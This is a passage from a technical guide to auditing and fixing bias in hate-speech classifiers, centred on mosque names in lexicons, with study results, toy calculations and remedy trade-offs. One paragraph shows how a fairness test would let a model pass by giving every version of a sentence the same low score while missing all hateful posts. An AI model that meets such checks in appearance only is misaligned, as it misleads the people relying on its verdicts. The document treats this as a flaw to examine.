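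The commercial audit found the other large errors by comparing different texts about different groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it flagged at least 185 harmless texts. That is a serious failure, but the word "Jewish" may not be the cause. In GLM's case, the group word did not explain most of the errors on statements about Black people.

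Google's service had a pinned AUC of 0.50 for ToxiGen texts about Muslims, no better than chance, yet swapping in words for Muslims did not raise its scores much. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that other words in the texts, such as "Islam", may have caused the errors. Their SHAP analysis of wrongly flagged texts also found that "mohammed" and "israeli" raised scores in some of the services. A system may therefore pass a test that swaps in the word "Muslim" and still give a text a higher score because it contains a personal name.

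The SHAP analysis covered only texts that a service had misclassified, so it doesn't show how often "mohammed" causes a false positive. Some of these apparent errors may have been correct classifications. Two of the researchers read a sample of the false positives and judged 10% of OpenAI's and 13% of Perspective's to be hateful.

Wang and Song's results weaken the general claim that naming a group triggers a flag. The EU agency's 2022 template results remain sound evidence about the English classifiers it built, but current language models may behave differently. For two of the four models Wang and Song tested, unflagged hate against women was a more pressing problem.

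However, HateCheck's shared templates don't test the most important cases for a mosque list, because they contain group words rather than the names of people, places or institutions. They are also short and in English, and Wang and Song tested no American or European models. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen its sentences in training. Even a model that made no mistakes on 96 harmless templates could have an actual false positive rate of up to about 3% on similar sentences, and that limit doesn't apply to different kinds of text, such as a long appeal for donations from Elm Road Mosque.

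MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 cases that quote or refer to hate speech to challenge it, even though some of its reasons mentioned the quotation. The errors were spread evenly across groups, so excess error would not reveal them. But people whose mosque has received a threat may well quote the threat when they ask for help, and a classifier with this weakness could remove their post. This risk is a reason to test longer posts.

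### Lists attached to language models

A language model doesn't need a lexicon, but developers may add one to catch rare words or make verdicts easier to explain. In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) built vocabularies of derogatory terms in English, French and Greek from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary. They used a language model to help cut 11,310 candidate English entries to 3,904. Two legal experts checked about 10% of these and found over 90% of the sample satisfactory.

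The system checks each post in two ways. In the first, ordinary software looks for words from the vocabulary, and a language model then reads the post with the dictionary description of any match and decides whether the word is used offensively. In the second, the model judges the whole post without the vocabulary. The system flags the post if either check is positive.

The researchers tested it on 600 English tweets, each labelled by three people, and discarded those with no majority label. The smaller model in the table is an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama.

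| Model | Vocabulary | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No | 93% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Yes | 92% | 89% |
| Smaller model | No | 87% | 78% |
| Smaller model | Yes | 82% | 82% |

With Claude, the vocabulary helped the system find many more hateful tweets with little loss of precision. With the smaller model, the gain was modest and precision fell by five points. If half the tweets were hateful, the false positive rate rose from about 6% to 8% with Claude and from about 12% to 18% with the smaller model. These figures combine all groups, so they don't show whose harmless tweets the system flagged.

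This is a much more careful use of a list than the block list that hid #AlAqsa, because a match only triggers a second check. But if the system flags a post whenever either check does, the list can add false positives and never remove any. Suppose a team added a list of mosque names in the same way. If the general check wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts that name a mosque, and the check for listed names independently flags 3%, the combined rate is 4.9%. Someone with access to the system can measure the list's effect without retraining by switching the list off and running the same posts again.

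Evaluations of a model's explanations can also use lists. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) scores each explanation by averaging the results of four checks: whether it states a conclusion, whether it quotes text that influenced the verdict, whether it names a protected group, and whether these elements are consistent with the verdict. The third check matches the explanation against a list of groups, which can come from the United Nations, a company's policy or the user.

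A non-hateful verdict fails the consistency check in Hu and Lee's formula if the explanation names a listed group. Suppose a model correctly labels a prayer notice non-hateful and explains, "This post tells Muslims when prayers start and attacks nobody." If "Muslims" is on the list, the explanation fails the check, although it is what a moderator would want to read. The problem may not show in the overall score, because naming the group also earns a point under the third part.

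Hu and Lee present the score as a diagnostic tool, and it measures explanations rather than moderating posts. The risk would come from using the consistency check to choose or train a moderation model, because the check would favour models that avoid mentioning Muslims when they approve a post. An auditor can test for this bias by taking correct explanations of harmless posts and comparing the scores of those that name a group with the scores of those that don't.

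Language models can also write the lists. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds model-written lists of harmful trigger words to training examples. If such a list included "mosque", it could teach a new classifier to associate the word with harmful content, even though no person had chosen it. The team should keep these lists and check them like any other lexicon.

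### Repeating an audit after Perspective closes

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen and that the company will not help users move to another one. Researchers will then be unable to repeat many earlier audits on the original system. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective.

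Repeating those audits was already difficult, because Jigsaw retrained the models without giving them public version numbers. The researchers cite a 2023 study that rescored a widely used collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Anyone comparing an old published figure with a new one could have mistaken this change in Perspective for a change in the texts or models under study.

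To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores, recorded between 22 May and 28 August 2026, for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. The archive includes HateCheck and Dixon and colleagues' templates, so researchers can calculate Wang and Song's excess error for Perspective on the same sentences, at any threshold. This would remove one of the differences that make the 2024 and 2026 audits hard to compare.

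The archive also covers texts from the 2025 audit of commercial services, so researchers can check whether the audit's findings about Perspective still held in mid-2026. They can't use it to recover the scores of earlier versions, and it identifies the texts only by record identifiers, so some texts may no longer be available. After the closure, nobody will be able to put a mosque's name into a new sentence and see how Perspective's score changes. Teams that already have access can run such tests until the end of December.

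Switching to another hosted service doesn't solve the problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's free moderation service keeps the same name when the model behind it is updated. They recommend models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, which an auditor can store and run again years later. A stored copy of a different model won't show what a commercial service did to users' posts, but it gives the auditor a fixed point of comparison when that service changes.

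If an auditor accesses a model through a reseller, a sudden rise in false positives after an apparent update may mean only that the reseller has switched models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a paper on resellers that misstate which model they provide, urges conference organisers to treat unverified third-party access as a risk to reproducibility.

An auditor who wants to repeat a test should save the exact sentences, the full instructions, the model's name and version, the settings, the provider, the date and every raw output. Scores are worth keeping even if the platform uses only verdicts, so a later auditor can apply a different threshold. Some language models' stated confidence is a poor substitute for these scores. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its mistakes.

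## Choosing a remedy and counting its cost

A team whose classifier wrongly flags posts about mosques can change the list of names and places, the training posts, the training objective or what happens after a flag. The choice depends partly on access, since customers of a hosted service can't retrain its model. It also depends on how many more missed threats the team will accept to reduce the number of wrongly flagged posts.

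### Deleting, restricting or masking the list

Deleting the proxy features is the remedy that takes the least work. The four training runs show whether this would reduce the errors and how many more threats the classifier would miss.

A milder remedy is to count a listed name only when it appears alongside hostile language. The table compares both with a third remedy, which scores three versions of each post (naming listed mosques, unlisted mosques or churches) and averages the results. All the scores come from the toy classifier, with its other weights unchanged and a threshold of 0.5.

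| Post | Original | List deleted | Name counts only beside a violent verb | Averaged over swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramadan timetable for three listed mosques | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Threat to burn Elm Road Mosque (listed) | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Same threat, Mill Lane Mosque (unlisted) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| News report of attempted arson at Elm Road Mosque | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

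All three remedies stop the classifier from flagging the timetable, but none separates the threat from the news report, because those two posts have identical counts. Telling them apart requires a person or a classifier that uses more of the context.

Restricting the mosque list also makes the result depend on a list of violent verbs. "Burned my tongue on the soup at Elm Road Mosque's open day" scores 0.79, while an insult that calls the congregation vermin scores 0.12. The verb list therefore needs the same checks for ambiguous and missing entries as the mosque list.

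Masking replaces every listed word with the same neutral placeholder, in both training posts and new ones. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, tested this on toxicity classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments. Their original classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. After masking, both scored 0.61.

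The scores were equal, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier now flagged both sentences. It had learned to associate the placeholder with hate speech because of the words the placeholder replaced, and it scored the placeholder alone at 0.54. "Some people are Christian" scored only 0.16, because the researchers had left "Christian" off the masking list to test how the method handled unfamiliar terms.

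The result therefore depends on which words share a placeholder. If only mosque names get one, the classifier can use it as a proxy for Muslims, just as it used the names. If mosques, schools and shops all share one, the classifier can no longer tell that an arson threat concerns a place of worship. *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (2020) describes replacing names with broad tags for people or organisations, and warns that this discards important information about the sentence. One placeholder for all places of worship is a sensible compromise for a general hate-speech classifier, but it would remove information that a detector of anti-Muslim hate needs.

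### Adding harmless posts

A team can also train the classifier on more harmless uses of a word instead of hiding the word. Dixon and colleagues took the identity terms most over-represented in toxic comments and added harmless passages containing each term until the share of toxic texts among those with the term matched the share in the whole collection. They matched the shares separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short.

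The passages came from Wikipedia articles, and the researchers assumed they were harmless. They labelled 1,000 of the passages as a check and found that 99.5% were harmless. They added 4,620 passages to the 127,820 training comments, and trained a control model with 4,620 random passages instead to see whether extra data alone would help. The table gives the equality differences defined earlier and the AUC on ordinary comments.

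| Training data | False positive differences | False negative differences | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| With random passages | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| With selected passages | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

The selected passages cut the differences in false positive rates by 29% with almost no loss of overall performance, but most of the disparity remained. The control shows that the choice of passages mattered. Jigsaw used the same techniques in a later version of Perspective, and Borkan and colleagues found that bias in that version's scores for template sentences had fallen but not disappeared.

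At the invented rates used earlier, Vidgen and Yasseri's thinned training set would contain about 268 hateful tweets with a listed word and 27 harmless ones. The whole set has one harmless tweet for every two hateful ones, so matching that balance would take about 134 harmless tweets with a listed word, which means adding 107. The thinning would have discarded about 159 such tweets, so the researchers could have added ones they had already labelled.

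A team without such a reserve has to collect and label new posts. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) notes the cost of doing so and instead gives the existing examples different weights. In the mosque example, counting each of the 27 harmless tweets five times would restore the balance, but the classifier would still have only 27 different harmless uses to learn from.

Encyclopaedia passages have a similar limit, because they don't resemble prayer notices or appeals for donations. A classifier could learn that encyclopaedic prose is harmless without learning much about how people discuss their own mosque. Harmless posts from the platform are a better source.

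Balancing can also narrow the gaps between groups for one kind of error and widen them for another. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested it with a BERT classifier on news-site comments about Christians, Muslims and Jews. They added up the differences between each group's error rate and the average of the three. Balancing the training comments by both group and label reduced this total from 5.8 to 3.1 percentage points for false positives, but raised it from 30.9 to 33.1 for false negatives. None of the standard remedies they tried improved every measure.

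### Penalising reliance on the words

Kennedy and colleagues left the training posts alone and changed what the algorithm tries to minimise. Their loss function is

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the ordinary training loss, which is large when the model's predictions disagree with the labels. The sum runs over the listed words in a post. φ(w) is the average drop in the hate score when the software masks the word w, and the word ranking uses the same measure. The developer sets α, the strength of the penalty.

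In the toy classifier, masking one mosque name always lowers z by 1.5, whatever else the post contains, so each name adds 2.25α to the loss. Only shrinking the weight reduces this penalty, which amounts to partial deletion. In BERT, however, φ is an average over contexts, so training can bring it close to zero while "muslim" still raises the score in some sentences. Kennedy and colleagues wanted a model that matches group words with the right context in this way instead of ignoring them.

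The table gives their results for the model trained on Gab posts, averaged over ten training runs. The last row shows the word-removal experiment from the section on ablation. The counts of wrongly flagged Gab posts are estimates based on the published precision and recall.

| Model | F1 on Gab | Hateful Gab posts found | Harmless Gab posts wrongly flagged, of 1,214 | News articles correctly left unflagged |
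|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 67.9 | 66.8% | about 107 | 77.8% |
| Mild penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 69.0% | about 109 | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 69.4% | about 143 | 90.1% |
| Words removed | 63.4 | 60.1% | about 107 | 89.8% |

The mild penalty reduced false alarms on the news articles with no visible downside. The F1 score also rose, but this is weak evidence of better detection because scores varied from run to run by more than this increase.

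The strong penalty did as well as removal on the articles and found about 35 more of the 372 hateful Gab posts. But it wrongly flagged about a third more harmless Gab posts than the untreated model did. This may be because the penalised model relies more on other hostile-sounding words; "traitor" and "blamed" both rose in its ranking of influential words. The strong penalty therefore looks attractive for a site where people mostly share news, but much less so for one like Gab.

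When Purohit and colleagues repeated the mild setting on Gab, the F1 score rose from 60.1 to 64.2 and the share of articles left unflagged rose from 70.5% to 74.6%. The original experiment found a similar gain on articles. On the Stormfront posts, the strong setting raised the share of articles left unflagged from 92.3% to 95.4% in the original experiment but lowered it from 91.9% to 90.9% in the repetition.

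The penalty suits a team that trains its own language model and has time for longer training runs. In the original experiment, it increased the time for one pass through the training posts from 5 minutes to 19. For a gazetteer, the software should again mask the whole name.

### Training for equal scores

Garg and colleagues also penalised the model during training, but for giving different scores to two versions of the same sentence. Their loss function is

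L = J + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the ordinary training loss, and g is the score before the model converts it to a value between 0 and 1, like z in the toy classifier. The sentence x′ is a copy of x with a different identity term, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a threat has a z of 1.3 when it names a listed mosque and −0.2 when it names an unlisted one, the pair adds 1.5λ to the loss.

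At the strongest setting, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.14. The average gap between versions of a harmless comment fell from 0.140 to 0.002 for the 35 terms used in training, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for 12 terms kept out of training. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed. Harmless comments that name a mosque opened after training may therefore still get unequal scores.

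Although the AUC held steady, the treated model did worse on toxic comments with identity terms. It missed 83 that the original model had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 were toxic because of the group they named, so the same comment about another group should get a different label.

Even when the penalty applied only to harmless comments, the embeddings of the identity terms became nearly interchangeable, and the gap between versions of toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029.

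For a mosque list, the safest pairs match a listed mosque with an unlisted one. The correct label is the same for both, even in a threat, so the penalty would reduce the effect of being on the list without teaching the model to treat mosques like shops. As in a substitution test, a mosque and a church are a valid pair for a detector of anti-Muslim hate only in harmless sentences. After applying the penalty, the team would still have to check how well the model detects threats.

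### When the team can't retrain the model

Averaging scores over swapped names works even with a hosted service. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggested this method but did not test it. In the toy example, averaging gives a threat the same score whichever place in the swap set it names, so the unlisted mosque gains the protection the listed one had.

But the average depends on which places are in the set. With one listed mosque and two unlisted places, the threat averages 0.56. With six unlisted places instead of two, it falls just below 0.5, and the classifier misses every version. The team would have to choose the threshold again on labelled posts. Each version also takes another query, and the software needs a list or named entity recognition to find the name.

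If a model gives only verdicts, the team can run the sentence with each of the seven group words and take the majority verdict. Wang and Song found that changing only the group word changed Hy4's verdict on 10.5% of hateful templates and MiniMax's on 0.9%. A majority vote would probably catch most of the hateful sentences about women that Hy4 missed. With MiniMax, it would require extra model calls for almost no benefit.

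Changing the instruction takes less work. When Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues told Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to judge fairly, the total difference in false positive rates between the three religions fell from 21.1 to 4.7 points. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 80.5%, but the differences in accuracy between the religions grew slightly.

A model can follow an instruction to give equal scores and still fail to detect hate speech. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) show a language model several versions of a sentence and tell it to keep their scores within 0.02 of each other. To avoid identical values, the prompt asks for small offsets in a repeating pattern of −0.01, 0 and +0.01. The variance of that pattern is 0.000067, almost exactly what the paper reports for most of its treated models. The test used only hateful posts and didn't measure accuracy, so a model that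 scored every version at 0.05 would have passed despite missing every hateful post.

Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, also measure accuracy. They add a short set of rules to the prompt and leave the platform's policy and the model unchanged. A stronger model writes the rules from the smaller model's mistakes on a few hundred labelled posts. Within each part of the policy, the smaller model checks exceptions before violations, and every rule includes the cases where it does not apply. The smaller model also cites the rule behind each verdict, so developers can drop or rewrite rules that cause new mistakes.

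On 500 test posts from Twitter and Gab, ten such rules raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 60% to 69%. They corrected 79 labels but made 37 correct ones wrong. Among posts that mentioned one of eight groups but weren't hate speech, the share labelled as hate speech fell from 41% (56 of 137) to 17% (23 of 137). Among such posts about Islam, it fell from 11 of 19 to 4 of 19.

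On a second collection, the original prompt had mostly missed implied prejudice, so the method generated more rules for finding violations. Accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, but 5 of the 27 non-hateful posts about the tracked groups were labelled as hate speech, up from 2. These counts are too small to measure the harm. However, the method allows the false-positive rate to rise by up to ten percentage points when it selects rules, so a team worried about false positives should tighten that limit.

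The remaining option is to send matches to human review. Reading every post that names a mosque is rarely practical, since 100,000 posts at a minute each take 1,667 hours. A team can instead review only the posts that the classifier flags. This suits a platform whose moderators know the languages and places involved. It works poorly if moderators tend to trust the flag, or if the platform hides posts while they wait, because a notice about Friday prayers is useless if it appears after the prayers are over.

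### Should a detector react to a group's places?

Prabhakaran and colleagues say that a widely used model should ideally give a sentence the same score whichever person it names. Applied to buildings, this principle favours deletion, since a prayer notice should not be more likely to be taken down because its mosque is on a list. The argument against deletion is that people who hate a group often attack its places, so a detector that can't recognise a mosque will leave the group less protected. Garg and colleagues similarly warn that forcing equal scores across identity terms can harm the more vulnerable group.

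The Gab results support both claims. Removing the group words reduced false alarms on news articles, but the model missed more hateful posts. The model trained with the strong penalty reduced false alarms on the articles by the same amount and found slightly more hateful posts than the untreated model. Reducing false alarms on news therefore did not require missing more hateful posts, although the model with the strong penalty wrongly flagged more posts on Gab.

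The reason that opponents of deletion give explains only part of the loss. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, 56 of the 83 newly missed comments did not depend on which group they named. If those comments were toxic whoever they targeted, a better classifier should be able to catch them from the rest of the sentence.

These experiments changed how models treat words for groups, not the names of buildings, and none counted how many attacks on mosques the models missed. The effect could be larger for places, because the name may be the only sign that a threat concerns religion. For example, without the name, "Someone should burn Elm Road Mosque to the ground" becomes an ordinary arson threat.

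A group's protection after a remedy also has to be compared with the protection other groups get. In the toy classifier, deleting the list lowers the score for a threat against Elm Road Mosque to 0.45, the same as for a threat against Mill Lane Church. For a general hate-speech classifier, the better remedy is to detect threats against both, which a list of mosques alone can't do.

A car park notice should get the same score whichever name it contains, but this should not be a rule for threats. Deleting a list is reasonable when the list is faulty or when tests show that the classifier would miss few threats without it. Otherwise, the team should first try remedies that let the classifier keep using the name in hostile contexts.

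### A worked decision

Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts that name mosques, of which 2% are hateful. A proposed remedy cuts the false positive rate from 15% to 6% but raises the false negative rate from 20% to 30%.

| | Current classifier | With the remedy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts flagged, of 98,000 | 14,700 | 5,880 | −8,820 |
| Hateful posts missed, of 2,000 | 400 | 600 | +200 |
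| All flags | 16,300 | 7,280 | −9,020 |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 90% | 81% | −9 points |

If every flagged post is removed, the remedy spares about 44 harmless posts for each extra hateful post it misses. The team should adopt it unless it considers one missed hateful post worse than 44 wrongful removals. The general formula for this break-even number, where p is the share of posts that are hateful, is

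break-even = (fall in false positive rate / rise in false negative rate) × (1 − p) / p

Here that is (0.09 / 0.10) × (0.98 / 0.02) = 44.1. With the same error rates, the number would be about 179 if 0.5% of the posts were hateful and about 8 if 10% were. If 44% were hateful, as estimated for Vidgen and Yasseri's far-right accounts, it would be about 1, so the same remedy would be much harder to justify.

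The calculation changes if flagged posts stay up until a moderator reviews them. Suppose moderators remove 5% of the harmless posts they see and keep 10% of the hateful ones.

| | Current classifier | With the remedy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts removed | 735 | 294 | −441 |
| Hateful posts left up | 560 | 740 | +180 |
| Review time at one minute per post | 272 hours | 121 hours | −150 hours |

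The remedy now spares only about 2.5 harmless posts for each extra hateful post left up. A team that considers a missed hateful post ten times as bad as a wrongful removal should adopt the remedy if it removes every flagged post. If moderators review flagged posts first, the team should keep the current classifier, provided the moderators have another 150 hours for the work.

Four out of five flags are mistaken even with the remedy, so automatic removal is hard to defend with or without it. The team might keep the current classifier for review and look for a separate, much stricter rule for automatic removal.

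The 200 extra misses may also differ in severity. If 20 are threats of violence and the rest are insults, the team should read those 20 and look for a rule that sends similar posts to review. Muslims bear many of the harms from both kinds of error, because they lose notices when the classifier flags too much and receive more abuse when it flags too little. The team should ask local mosques how they weigh these harms before it settles on a ratio.

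### What to record and when to retest

The record should contain enough detail for someone who was not involved to repeat the decision. It should include the counts behind both error rates before and after the change, separately for posts that name a listed place, posts that name an unlisted one, and other posts about the group. It should also include the threshold, what happens when a post is flagged, the remedies the team rejected, the ratio it used to weigh the errors, and the person who approved the decision. The checklist for the list should be kept in the same file.

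If a system cites rules, the team can keep a record for each one. Badhe and Tiwari count the verdicts that each rule corrected, left correct, made wrong or left wrong. They also count the false positives it removed or caused on posts about tracked groups. One exception rule removed 14 of these false positives and caused none, although it was right on only 30 of the 63 training posts for which the model cited it. A team that looked only at accuracy might delete it.

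A change to the model, list, threshold or policy should trigger a retest. So should a switch from review to removal, because the earlier decision may no longer hold. A retest is also due whenever the list is due for review, whether because of a set date or an event such as news about a listed mosque.

A problem can persist years after developers start trying to fix it. Jigsaw had been working on Perspective's scores for the word "gay" for years when *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested Perspective on texts written by language models. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". The paper set out to repeat an earlier study, which had not found this pattern.

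A retest can be fairly small if it only has to catch a complete relapse. By the earlier formula, distinguishing a false positive rate of 6% from one of 15% takes about 180 harmless posts per period that name a mosque, while detecting a rise from 6% to 9% takes about 1,200. Each retest requires new posts, because a team that keeps adjusting the classifier to the same ones will eventually fit it to their peculiarities.
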